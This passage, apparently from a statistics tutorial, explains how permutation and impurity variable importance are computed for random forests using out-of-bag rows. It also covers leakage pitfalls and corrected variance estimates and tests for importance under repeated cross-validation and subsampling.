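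In a forest of 500 trees, a typical row is out of bag for about 184 of them. The average of their predictions is the row's out-of-bag prediction, though in classification the trees vote instead. Comparing these predictions with the outcomes for all rows gives the out-of-bag error. Breiman argued that this error estimate removes the need for a separate test set, citing his earlier experiments, in which it was as accurate as a test set of the same size as the training set.

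To compute importance scores, Breiman shuffled one variable's values in each tree's out-of-bag rows and saved the classes that the tree then predicted for those rows. When all 1,000 trees were finished, he took the majority vote for each row and compared the error rate of these votes with the out-of-bag error on intact data. The forest used every row for both training and scoring, but no tree scored a row that it had trained on.

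### Three formulas for one score

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, read the code of four software packages, each with about half a million users in 2020, and found that they define permutation importance in three different ways. In the formulas below, $T_m(x)$ is the prediction of tree $m$, $F(x)$ is the average prediction of all $M$ trees, and $x_i^{\pi}$ is row $i$ after shuffling the predictor being measured.

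The train/test score applies the whole forest to $n$ held-out rows, as in the previous section:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(y_i - F(x_i^{\pi})\big)^2 - \big(y_i - F(x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

The tree-by-tree score needs no held-out rows. It computes an importance for every tree on that tree's own out-of-bag rows, and then averages over the trees. If $O_m$ is the set of out-of-bag rows of tree $m$ and $N_m$ is their number, the score is

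$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i \in O_m}\Big[\big(y_i - T_m(x_i^{\pi_m})\big)^2 - \big(y_i - T_m(x_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\pi_m$ is a separate shuffle for each tree. Bénard and colleagues name this version after Breiman and Adele Cutler, who wrote the original software together.

The forest-level score, which they name after the two developers of randomForestSRC, averages the predictions before computing any error. Let $K_i$ be the number of trees that did not see row $i$. The out-of-bag predictions on intact and shuffled data are

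$$F^{\text{oob}}(x_i) = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{m:\, i \in O_m} T_m(x_i), \qquad F^{\text{oob}}_{\pi}(x_i) = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{m:\, i \in O_m} T_m(x_i^{\pi_m}),$$

and the score is the mean squared error of $F^{\text{oob}}_{\pi}$ minus that of $F^{\text{oob}}$.

Both out-of-bag versions go back to Breiman. In *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, Ishwaran and Lu (2018) quote the tree-by-tree definition of importance from the Breiman–Cutler software manual. Breiman (2001) pooled the votes of all out-of-bag trees before counting errors, which is closer to the forest-level version.

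| Score | Error of | Rows | Packages offering it in 2021 | Limit with independent predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train/test | Whole forest | Held-out | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC | Twice the variance explained |
| Tree-by-tree | Single trees | Out-of-bag | randomForest, ranger, randomForestSRC | Twice the variance explained |
| Forest-level | Whole forest | Out-of-bag | randomForestSRC | Once the variance explained |

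The R package randomForest divides the tree-by-tree score by the standard deviation of the error differences. Bénard and colleagues call this questionable, because a useless predictor can have a standard deviation close to zero and so a high ratio. For example, a score of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.001 becomes 2, while a score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 1.

randomForestSRC no longer computes permutation importance by default. In the manual for version 3.10.0, from November 2026, the default is a method called "anti". Whenever a row reaches a split on the predictor, this method sends it to the side where its value does not belong, without shuffling any values. Ishwaran and Kogalur made the change for speed and warn that the new method may be less accurate when one class is much rarer than the other. Users who want permutation importance have to set `importance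 = "permute"`.

### Why the numbers differ by a factor of two

The last column of the table comes from a theorem of Bénard and colleagues. The variance explained by a predictor is its removal importance, which compares the best possible models with and without it. With independent predictors, the train/test and tree-by-tree scores converge to twice this variance as the sample grows, and the forest-level score converges to the variance itself.

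To see where the factor comes from, suppose that a standardised predictor has a coefficient of 0.5 and that every tree has learned this relation perfectly. The predictor explains a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. The train/test score replaces each row's value with an independent draw, so the average squared change in the prediction is 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. The same happens within each tree in the tree-by-tree score.

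In the forest-level score, a row receives a different random value in each of its 184 out-of-bag trees. These values average close to the predictor's mean, so the mean effectively replaces the row's own value. The prediction moves from $0.5x$ to about zero, an average squared distance of 0.25. With $K$ out-of-bag trees, the average squared distance is $0.25(1 + 1/K)$, which is 0.50 for a single tree.

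The same predictor can score 0.50 in ranger and 0.25 in randomForestSRC, even when the two forests are equally good, because the packages use different formulas for permutation importance. If the predictors are independent, the scores differ by the same factor for every predictor, so the ranking does not change. If the predictors depend on each other, the ranking can also differ.

The result also depends on the software's settings. The importance function in randomForestSRC groups the trees into blocks of ten by default. Ishwaran and Kogalur write in *vimp.rfsrc* that this number "balances between ensemble-level and tree-level estimates". A row is out of bag for three or four trees in a typical block. If the package averages those trees' predictions before computing the error, the example above would give about 0.33.

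Null predictors also behave differently under the forest-level score. Suppose the trees have learned a spurious slope of 0.3 on a useless standardised column. The expected train/test and tree-by-tree scores are zero, as for any null predictor on unseen rows. In the forest-level score, averaging over many shuffles removes the spurious contribution from the predictions, which lowers the error by 0.3² = 0.09, so the expected score is −0.09. Slightly negative scores are therefore normal for null predictors under this definition, and the size of the most negative score is a less reliable guide to the noise than it is with a validation set.

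Ordinary forests do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the number of leaves must grow much more slowly than the number of rows and Breiman's trees are fully grown. But for independent predictors and squared error, the train/test and tree-by-tree scores have the same expected value even with fully grown trees, provided both forests train on the same number of rows. When the predictors are independent, a shuffled row has the same distribution as an intact one, so shuffling does not change the average squared prediction. The rest of the score is linear in the predictions, so averaging the trees before or after computing it gives the same result. A single tree predicts much worse than the forest, but this does not bias its score.

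### Out-of-bag rows or a split

The case for out-of-bag scores depends on how closely the out-of-bag error matches the forest's error on new rows. Bénard and colleagues compare the out-of-bag error with the error of a forest grown on one row fewer. They prove that, for a table of any fixed size, the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trees if each tree draws its rows without replacement.

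The gap exists because an out-of-bag prediction averages only about 37% of the trees. Let $V$ be the variance in a single tree's prediction due to its random resample and random splits. An average of $K$ trees has an extra error of $V/K$. The out-of-bag error is too high by about $0.23V$ with 10 trees, $0.018V$ with 100, and $0.0034V$ with 500. Breiman noticed that the out-of-bag error runs high with few trees and advised growing trees past the point where the test error settles.

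Growing more trees takes only computing time, whereas splitting the data leaves fewer rows for training and scoring. Bénard and colleagues therefore recommend either out-of-bag score over the train/test score, and they consider the forest-level score the most efficient for independent predictors. With 1,500 rows and a two-thirds split, each tree trains on about 632 different rows and the analyst scores the forest on 500. With out-of-bag scoring, each tree trains on about 948 different rows and all 1,500 contribute to the score.

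A separate data set is still useful to anyone who already has one. In a reply on scikit-learn's mailing list, *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance*, Sebastian (2018) expects an independent validation set to give more accurate results than out-of-bag rows. This doesn't contradict Bénard and colleagues, who consider a single sample that the analyst would have to divide.

The method works only for learners that resample. A linear regression or a support vector machine uses every training row, so it has no out-of-bag rows. Boosting can also draw a random subset of rows for each tree, but it fits each tree to the errors of the earlier ones, so a row left out of tree 50 has usually still influenced it through trees 1 to 49.

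Breiman's recipe applies to any learner that can be fitted many times. The analyst draws a few hundred resamples, fits the learner to each, and averages the predictions. The importance scores then describe the averaged model, which can differ from a single fit to all the rows. An analyst who wants to keep the single fit can use one or more train-test splits instead.

### How to lose the protection by accident

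General permutation functions take a fitted model and a table of data, and they don't account for which trees trained on which rows. If the analyst passes in the forest's own training rows, the forest predicts each one as it would a new row, using all of its trees, including the 63% that trained on it.

For a regression forest with fully grown trees, the damage is easy to calculate. A tree that trained on row $i$ returns the outcome $y_i$ exactly, and the remaining trees together give the out-of-bag prediction. The forest's prediction for its own training row is therefore

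$$F(x_i) \approx 0.632\,y_i + 0.368\,F^{\text{oob}}(x_i).$$

The training residual is 0.368 times the out-of-bag residual, so the training mean squared error is 0.368², or about 13.5%, of the out-of-bag error. If the out-of-bag error is 50, the training error is about 6.8. Each outcome has a weight of 0.632 in its own prediction, so by the covariance formula the optimism is about $1.26\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Shuffling a column removes part of each row's fit to its own outcome, which is why the random columns in the Titanic example had high importance scores on the training data.

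Bénard and colleagues found that scikit-learn offered only the train/test version of permutation importance, so its users need held-out rows even for a forest. In randomForestSRC, the importance function uses the stored training data and out-of-bag predictions unless the user supplies a new table. Supplying the training table as new data would probably inflate the importances again because, according to the package's manual, out-of-bag predictions are only for the stored training data and quantile forests always use all trees to predict new data.

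Some analysts copy the rows of a rare class before fitting to balance the classes, which causes the same problem without any such mistake. If each rare row appears ten times, the probability that a tree leaves out all ten copies is only 0.368¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. Nearly every "out-of-bag" copy is therefore identical to a row in the tree's training sample.

Ishwaran and Lu found the milder version of this problem when they tried to bootstrap a whole forest. They resampled the table, which duplicated some rows, and the forest then resampled it again. Only about 16.4% of the original rows were in the resampled table but unseen by a given tree, compared with the usual 36.8%. They therefore scored each tree only on rows with no copy in its sample, counting each such row once.

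Repeated measurements cause trouble here too. With 20 recordings from each person, the chance that a tree leaves out all 20 recordings of a given person is about 2 in a billion, so the out-of-bag score doesn't measure how well the forest predicts for new people. Resampling people instead of rows fixes this, and randomForestSRC users can do it by specifying each tree's sample.

Leaks that bias a validation set, such as selecting predictors on the whole dataset, also bias out-of-bag estimates, and the forest software can introduce more. According to the randomForestSRC manual, out-of-bag error may be too low when the package fills in missing values over more than one round. The package's tuning function can also choose settings by out-of-bag error, in which case the same rows are used to tune the final forest and to score it.

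### The same cure for impurity importance

Impurity importance adds up how much each split reduces the variance of the outcomes in the training rows. It can therefore be inflated even when a random forest's out-of-bag predictions are sound. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, gave a forest four predictors for survival on the Titanic: age, sex, passenger class and the passenger's ID number. The ID number ranked third by impurity importance, even after he shuffled the IDs. Permutation importance on out-of-bag rows did not inflate its importance.

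Recomputing every split's variance reduction on the tree's out-of-bag rows hardly helps. Dividing any set of rows into two groups and measuring the variance around each group's own mean can never increase the variance, so a useless split still gets a positive score.

Li and colleagues found a repair that works. They had shown that impurity importance is the covariance, over a tree's training rows, between the outcome and the predictor's contribution to the prediction. Their corrected measure, MDI-oob, leaves the contributions as the tree learned them and takes the average over the out-of-bag rows:

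$$\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i \in O_m} f_{m,j}(x_i)\,y_i.$$

Here $f_{m,j}(x_i)$ is the total change in the prediction of tree $m$ at its splits on predictor $j$, as row $i$ passes down the tree.

Suppose a split on a useless predictor sends half of the rows each way. The training outcomes average zero before the split, then +0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right, so the impurity importance is 0.25. The out-of-bag rows happen to average −0.2 on the left and +0.2 on the right. The variance reduction recomputed on those rows is 0.04, which is still positive. MDI-oob multiplies the learned changes by the new averages, 0.5 × (−0.2) on the left and −0.5 × 0.2 on the right, and averages the products to get −0.10. If the out-of-bag averages were reversed, it would give +0.10, and over many useless splits the positive and negative values cancel.

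Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, derived nearly the same score in a different way. For regression, they add the error reduction on the training rows to the error reduction on the out-of-bag rows, using the means learned in training for both. In the example, these reductions are 0.25 and −0.45, and their sum, −0.20, is twice the MDI-oob value. Zhou and Hooker prove that a predictor scores zero on average if it is unrelated to the outcome in every rectangular region of the predictor space.

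The usual Gini impurity is the chance that two rows drawn at random from a node belong to different classes. For two classes, the corrected impurity is the chance that a random training row and a random out-of-bag row from the node belong to different classes. If 20% of the training rows in a node belong to class A but 90% of the out-of-bag rows do, the out-of-bag rows alone have a fairly low impurity of 0.18. The corrected impurity is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, which is high because the class proportions differ so much between the two sets of rows. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, shows that this formula is equivalent to Zhou and Hooker's score, and places it in a family of scores that penalise the gap between the training and out-of-bag proportions.

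Li and colleagues tested the measures on 1,000 simulated rows with 50 independent predictors. Five of the ten predictors with the fewest distinct values affected the outcome, which is the hardest case for impurity importance. They also tested the measures on real genomic measurements with simulated outcomes. The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a relevant predictor scores higher than a null one, for forests of fully grown trees.

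| Importance measure | Simulated, classification | Simulated, regression | Genomic, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity on training rows | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Impurity recomputed on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

In the first column, ordinary impurity importance ranked a null predictor above a relevant one 88% of the time, much worse than guessing. MDI-oob reversed this. In the simulated regression, the correction only brought the ranking up to chance, because removing a bias does not recover a signal that the forest has hardly learned. Li and colleagues explain the poor results of permutation importance in the same way. When a forest predicts badly, shuffling a relevant predictor changes its accuracy about as little as shuffling a null one.

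These numbers depend on the forest's settings. When Loecher repeated the simulated classification with three candidate predictors per split instead of ten, permutation importance reached 0.65, compared with 0.10 for ordinary impurity importance and 0.92 for the best corrected version.

Zhou and Hooker ran a similar test with one informative predictor and nine null ones that had more distinct values. In trees of depth 10, ordinary impurity importance ranked the informative predictor last in all 100 repetitions. With their correction, its average rank was 1.55 in regression and 1.69 in classification. They also added a column of random numbers to US census data on income. This column ranked third of 14 by ordinary impurity importance and scored close to zero after the correction.

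## Repeating the split, and putting intervals on the result

Learners without out-of-bag rows need a split into training and held-out data, and another split of the same table can give a quite different importance score. Averaging the scores over repeated splits reduces this variation. The analyst can also compute an interval from the spread of the scores, if the calculation allows for the rows that the splits share.

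### How much one split can vary

In a linear model with 10 independent standardised predictors and a noise variance of 1, a predictor with a coefficient of 0.5 has a population importance of 0.50. With 200 training rows and 100 validation rows, its score varies from one data set to the next for three reasons.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation it adds |
|---|---|
| Shuffles (the average of ten) | 0.04 |
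| Validation rows (which 100 rows the score uses) | 0.12 |
| Refits (which 200 rows the model learned from) | 0.07 |

The combined standard deviation is about 0.15, so a single split will usually give a score between 0.2 and 0.8. Two equally important predictors could easily get 0.35 and 0.65. More shuffles would remove only the smallest of the three components of this variation.

Flexible learners can vary more. A decision tree may never split on a predictor, which gives that predictor an importance of zero, yet split on it when trained on a slightly different sample (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021, *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*). In *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I*, the galaxy study mentioned earlier, a random forest's R² on held-out rows averaged 0.64 over 100 splits of the same 132 rows,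 with a standard deviation of 0.19.

### Ways to repeat the split

The most common scheme is k-fold cross-validation.

1. Divide the rows at random into $k$ folds of about equal size, usually five or ten.
2. Fit the model on all the folds except one, including any tuning and any preprocessing that uses the outcome.
3. Compute permutation importance on the fold left out, averaging several shuffles.
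4. Repeat until every fold has been left out once, and average the $k$ scores.

In cross-validation, each row is a validation row exactly once. The analyst can then draw new folds and repeat the procedure. Very small folds are best avoided because a shuffle can leave some rows in place, which makes the expected importance score 20% too low in a fold of five.

Repeated subsampling is simpler. The analyst draws, say, two thirds of the rows without replacement, fits the model to them, scores it on the remaining third, and repeats this $m$ times. The analyst can choose the number of refits and the size of the validation set separately, whereas in cross-validation the number of folds fixes both. The drawback is that some rows end up in the validation set more often than others.

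Khan and colleagues recommend subsampling in the text of their 2025 paper. They prefer it to bagging, which trains on bootstrap samples, because bagging can make the predictions of learners other than random forests unstable. However, the algorithm they print has an extra step:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the full table, which means drawing rows with replacement.
2. Split this sample into 67% for training and 33% for validation, fit the model and compute the importance. Do this ten times.
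3. Repeat both steps for 100 bootstrap samples and average the 1,000 scores.

Bootstrapping before splitting can put copies of one row on both sides of the split. The number of copies of a validation row in the training part follows roughly a Poisson distribution with mean 0.67, so about 49% of validation rows ($1 - e^{-0.67}$) also appear in the training part. In the nearest-neighbour example with two predictors, bootstrapping first would give the null predictor a score of about 1, half the population importance of the useful one. The earlier simulation results from Khan and colleagues don't have this problem, because they come from one plain split of each simulated data set.

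Roth reran a full cross-validation on each of 500 bootstrap samples to get 95% intervals for a classifier's AUC. The intervals contained the reference value on 66.9% of data sets for logistic regression, but on only 22.4% for decision trees. Copied rows are a likely reason for the difference, since decision trees gained more than any of the other five algorithms when he copied 10% or 30% of the scoring rows into the training part.

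The simplest remedy is to skip the bootstrap. An analyst who still wants to use it can train on a whole bootstrap sample and score the model on the rows left out of that sample, about 36.8% of the table, as a random forest does. Molnar and colleagues do this, but they warn that duplicate rows can still cause problems if the analyst tunes the model by splitting the bootstrap sample again.

### One model, or the average over refits

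Repeated splits don't measure the importance of any single model. Molnar and colleagues call the importance of one fitted model its model-PFI (PFI stands for permutation feature importance). The learner-PFI is the average importance over all the models that the same learning procedure would produce from different samples of the same size. If $I_d$ is the held-out score from refit $d$, the estimate of the learner-PFI is

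$$\bar I = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} I_d.$$

The model-PFI suits an audit of a model already in use. The learner-PFI is better when a claim about a predictor should hold up if someone else collected new data and fitted the same kind of model.

Averaging importance over several models instead of using one can change a conclusion. Molnar and colleagues used random forests to predict the quality of 1,599 wines from 11 chemical measurements. In a single forest, alcohol and sulphates had almost the same importance. When importance was averaged over 15 forests trained on bootstrap samples, alcohol was more important than sulphates, and their intervals didn't overlap.

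Software usually computes the model-PFI. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that can compute either. If the user passes a trained model and one held-out set, the package scores that model. If the user passes an untrained learner and a resampling scheme, it refits the learner on each split and averages the scores. Burk, Ewald and colleagues compared their package with six others in R and found that only vimp also provides intervals or tests, but vimp measures importance by removing features instead of shuffling them.

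Averaging over refits removes the variation that comes from a particular sample, but it doesn't remove systematic error. In the simulation by Khan and colleagues, XGBoost trained on 500 rows gives $X_5$ a score of 6.68, while its population importance is 8. More refits would only make the 6.68 more precise.

Molnar and colleagues show when the average does match the population importance. With squared error and independent predictors, it is enough that the predictions are right on average over training sets. They also give an exact formula for the gap in a single model. If the predictors are independent, it is

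$$\text{population importance} - \text{model-PFI} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f) - \mathrm{Cov}(f, \hat f)\big],$$

where the variance and covariance describe how the true mean $f$ and the fitted model $\hat f$ change as this predictor varies and the others stay fixed. For a linear model this becomes $2\beta_j(\beta_j - \hat\beta_j)$, which averages zero over refits under least squares but not for a learner that shrinks its estimates.

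### A variance for each source

For shuffles, the ordinary formula for the variance of a mean is enough. If $K$ shuffles of the same rows give the scores $I_1, \dots, I_K$ with mean $\hat I$, the estimated variance is

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(I_k - \hat I)^2.$$

It shows how far the average is likely to be from the score with unlimited shuffling, for this model and these validation rows only.

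For validation rows, Molnar and colleagues start from each row's own contribution $L_i$, which is the row's average loss over the shuffles minus its loss when intact. With $n_2$ validation rows, the variance of the model-PFI is

$$\frac{1}{n_2(n_2-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}(L_i - \hat I)^2.$$

The 95% interval is $\hat I$ plus or minus the 97.5% point of a t-distribution with $n_2 - 1$ degrees of freedom, multiplied by the square root of this variance. This interval requires a loss that can be computed row by row, which rules out AUC.

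The formula treats the contributions as independent, but they are not quite independent, because shuffling also places each row's predictor value in other rows. In the linear example with 100 validation rows and unlimited shuffles, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.106, while the correct value is 0.122. The error is larger when the outcome has little noise, and with no noise the formula gives half the correct standard deviation.

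For refits, the variance of the learner-PFI is

$$\left(\frac{1}{m} + c\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}(I_d - \bar I)^2,$$

and the interval uses a t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The constant $c$ is zero if every refit gets fresh data, and otherwise corrects for overlap between the splits. This variance already includes the other two sources, since every refit has its own shuffles and validation rows, so there is no need to add them. It also includes the learner's own randomness. Roth found that random forests differed enough between random seeds to change which of two algorithms looked better in 10.4% of cases.

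### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Refits on subsamples of one table share many of their rows, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each score has variance $v$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average of $m$ scores is then $v\rho + v(1-\rho)/m$, which never falls below $v\rho$ however often the analyst refits. The observed spread of the scores estimates only $v(1-\rho)$, because the part they have in common shifts them all by the same amount. Dividing one by the other gives

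$$\frac{\text{variance of the average}}{\text{observed variance of the scores}} = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The usual formula keeps only the $1/m$ term. In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed adding to it $c = n_2/n_1$, the number of validation rows divided by the number of training rows. This assumes that $\rho$ equals the share of rows used for validation. Molnar and colleagues call the correction rough because it assumes that only the number of shared rows matters, not which rows they are.

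With 15 refits and a split of 63.2% to 36.8%, $1/m$ is 0.067 and $c$ is 0.582. The corrected variance is 9.7 times the uncorrected one, so the interval is about 3.1 times as wide. If the 15 scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the uncorrected 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.58 and the corrected one from 0.24 to 0.76.

The size of the correction depends on the design. The table below gives both standard errors in units of the standard deviation of the scores.

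| Design | Refits | $c$ | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds, once | 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Subsampling, 63.2/36.8 | 15 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 3.1 |
| Subsampling, 90/10 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| Five folds, 20 times | 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 5.1 |

Repeating five-fold cross-validation 20 times takes 20 times the computing and makes the uncorrected interval very narrow, but most of that precision is false. The corrected standard error falls only from 0.67 to 0.51.

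Burk and colleagues repeat a recommendation by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues (2025) to use 25 subsamples with 90% of the rows for training. With 1,000 rows, this leaves 100 validation rows instead of the 368 in the 63.2/36.8 design, so each score varies more. If validation rows cause most of the variation, the standard deviation between scores is about 1.9 times as large, and the final standard errors of the two designs differ by less than 10%, even though the standard error of 0.39 in the table makes the 90% design look much better. The better reason to train on 90% is that a flexible learner has more data, so its scores are less biased.

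In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 50 differences in performance between two algorithms have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040, with nine times as many training rows as test rows. The ordinary paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.000055, and the corrected test gives 0.091. A permutation importance is also a difference between two errors on the same rows, so an importance of 0.025 with that standard deviation would get the same two p-values.

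No formula can fix this completely. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), which uses the corrected test to compare models of brain scans, cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data. The paper also notes that the test statistic keeps growing only if the study adds subjects.

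### How often the intervals are right

Molnar and colleagues tested their intervals in a simulation. For the linear data, they drew all predictors uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated the outcome as $x_1 - x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1. They fitted linear models, single trees and random forests 15 times each, computed a 95% interval for the learner-PFI, and repeated everything 10,000 times. The table shows the share of intervals that contained the true learner-PFI, which they computed from 10,000 separate runs.

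| Model | Rows | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected | Fresh data for each refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Linear model | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 100 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
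| Single tree | 100 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Single tree | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the basic formula works when the refits are independent, so the low coverage elsewhere comes from refits sharing rows. Without the correction, 95% intervals missed the true value about half the time or more. With it, coverage was close to 95% for the forests but not for the linear model. On a second, non-linear data set, coverage with the corrected bootstrap ranged from 0.67 for the linear model to 0.99 for the single tree.

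The linear model probably does worse because the two sides of a split are complementary. If the slope in the training rows is too steep, the slope in the held-out rows tends to be too shallow. The score is about twice the product of the two slopes, so these errors partly cancel and different splits of one table give similar scores. A new table would change both slopes in the same direction. The spread between splits is therefore a poor guide to the spread between tables, and multiplying it by a fixed factor isn't enough to correct it.

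When Molnar and colleagues increased the number of refits from 2 to 30, the intervals got narrower but their coverage got worse. They recommend about 15 refits, and the bootstrap for anyone who would rather have an interval that is too wide than too narrow. Burk and colleagues' package issues a warning if users request fewer than 10 refits.

Roth found a similar problem with AUC on real data. He compared intervals from five-fold cross-validation with the AUC on a separate half of the rows. The usual 95% interval contained that value 55% of the time. In a follow-up with three repeats of the folds, coverage was about 76% with the Nadeau–Bengio correction and about 87% with the standard deviation between folds, not divided by $\sqrt{5}$. The AUC on the separate half is itself an estimate, so even a perfect interval would have missed it more than 5% of the time.

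Bootstrapping the saved predictions from one round of cross-validation takes less computation because it needs no new fits. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of classifiers for eye-movement data, points out that this leaves out the variance from refitting, so the intervals are too narrow when refits differ.

All these coverage figures for importance refer to the learner-PFI. For XGBoost models trained on 500 rows, an interval can contain their average importance 95% of the time and still rarely contain the population importance.

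### Two analyses from 2026

The galaxy study used a random forest to predict the size of each of 132 simulated galaxies from four properties of its dark matter halo. It repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times and shuffled each predictor in the held-out fold of about 26 galaxies. Within each split, it set negative scores to zero and divided each score by the total, so the four predictors' shares add up to 1.

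| Predictor | Out-of-fold share | Out-of-bag share |
|---|---|---|
| Halo concentration | 0.389 | 0.395 |
| Halo spin | 0.231 | 0.235 |
| Inner density slope | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| Baryon fraction | 0.180 | 0.178 |

The agreement between the two columns is reassuring. Concentration ranked first in roughly 80% to 100% of the splits, depending on the importance measure. Spin and inner slope swapped ranks between measures, so the study sensibly treats them as tied. The study tuned the forest once on all 132 galaxies, so the held-out folds influenced the settings somewhat.

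Setting negative scores to zero gives even a null predictor a positive average share, so the 0.180 for baryon fraction shouldn't be judged against zero. The 100 splits also aren't independent experiments, as the factor of 5.1 in the design table shows.

*Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* applied its five-fold scheme to 86 trials from 20 studies. It shuffled each feature 200 times per fold, pooled the 1,000 importance ratios and reported their percentiles. The share of the largest class had an average ratio of 1.47 and was the only feature whose 2.5th percentile was above 1. Those percentiles show the range in which the ratio from a single shuffle on a single fold usually falls. They aren't a confidence interval for the average importance, because the model was refitted only five times.

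A more serious problem is that the folds separate trials from the same study. These trials have identical feature values because all 14 features describe the study, not the individual trial. One study contributed 27 of the 86 trials, and a random split spreads them over all the folds. The importance scores would be more convincing if each study stayed in one fold.

### Testing whether the importance is zero

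The variance formulas are least reliable for null predictors, which are the ones people most want to test. In a least-squares fit, for example, the population importance is $2\beta^2$, and with 1,000 rows and a noise variance of 1, the estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.032. An error of that size changes the estimated importance by about 4 × 0.5 × 0.032 = 0.063 if the true coefficient is 0.5, but by only 2 × 0.032² = 0.002 if it is zero.

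The estimate for a null predictor shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and it is distributed like a product of small errors, which is not normal even in large samples. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes this to the influence function, which describes how much each row moves an estimate. This function is zero when the importance is zero, so the central limit theorem no longer gives a normal distribution. According to the paper, there is no known fully valid test for permutation importance.

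The problem is smaller if we ask only whether one fitted model benefits from a predictor, because the held-out score of a null predictor then scatters evenly around zero. *AICO* (2025) gives a test for this that treats the model as fixed and uses held-out rows. It works for any model and doesn't rely on a large sample. A nonsignificant result may only mean that the model never learned to use the predictor. If a tree never splits on the predictor, every row's contribution is exactly zero, so there is nothing to test.

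**Permuting the outcome.** Altmann and colleagues proposed a test in 2010 that avoids the normal approximation by refitting the model to shuffled outcomes.

1. Compute the importance of every predictor as usual.
2. Shuffle the outcome column, refit the model and compute the importances again.
3. Repeat step 2 $B$ times, and count how many of the shuffled runs give the predictor an importance at least as high as the real one. Call this number $b$.
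4. The p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

Baygin and colleagues give an example in which four of 999 shuffles match or beat the real result. Adding one to both counts gives a p-value of 5/1000, or 0.005. *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) explains that the added ones prevent a p-value of zero. It also cites work by Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) on reducing the computation for random forests.

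This test can also be used with training scores, because the models refitted to shuffled outcomes fit noise too, which inflates their scores in a similar way. But any step that used the real outcome, such as selecting predictors, has to be repeated on each shuffled outcome.

The test is less likely to detect weak predictors when strong ones are present, because shuffling the outcome makes every predictor useless and turns the variation that the strong ones explained into noise. In the 100-row simulation by Khan and colleagues (2023), the noise variance was 25 and the useful predictors contributed another 13. Shuffling raises the noise variance to 38, so the scores of null predictors are about 1.5 times as large as in the real fit.

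**Hold-out forests.** Janitza and colleagues proposed a faster test for random forests in 2018. The analyst splits the rows into two halves, grows a forest on each half, scores each forest on the other half and averages each predictor's two importance scores. Scores for null predictors should scatter evenly around zero, so the negative scores show how large the positive ones could be by chance. The null distribution combines the zero and negative scores with copies of the negative scores made positive.

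Suppose 400 of 1,000 predictors have negative scores and none is exactly zero. Mirroring the negative scores gives a null distribution of 800 values, and a predictor gets a p-value of 0.005 if four of those values exceed its score. This method takes two forests instead of a thousand, but it needs many null predictors. With 14 predictors and three negative scores, the null distribution would have only six values.

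Zhao and Williamson describe how Williamson and colleagues test removal importance. They estimate the full model's error on one half of the data and the error of the model without the predictor on the other half. If both errors were estimated on the same rows, two equally good models would have nearly the same errors, and the difference would have almost no variance. On separate rows the errors are independent, so their difference has non-negligible variance and a roughly normal distribution even when the importance is zero.

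Splitting the rows in half greatly reduces power. With 1,000 rows, normal noise of variance 1 and perfectly learned models, each half gives a mean squared error with a standard error of 0.063, and the difference has a standard error of 0.089. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the estimated importance has to exceed about 0.15. A standardised predictor passes half the time if its coefficient is about 0.38, compared with about 0.05 for an ordinary t-test on the coefficient using all 1,000 rows.

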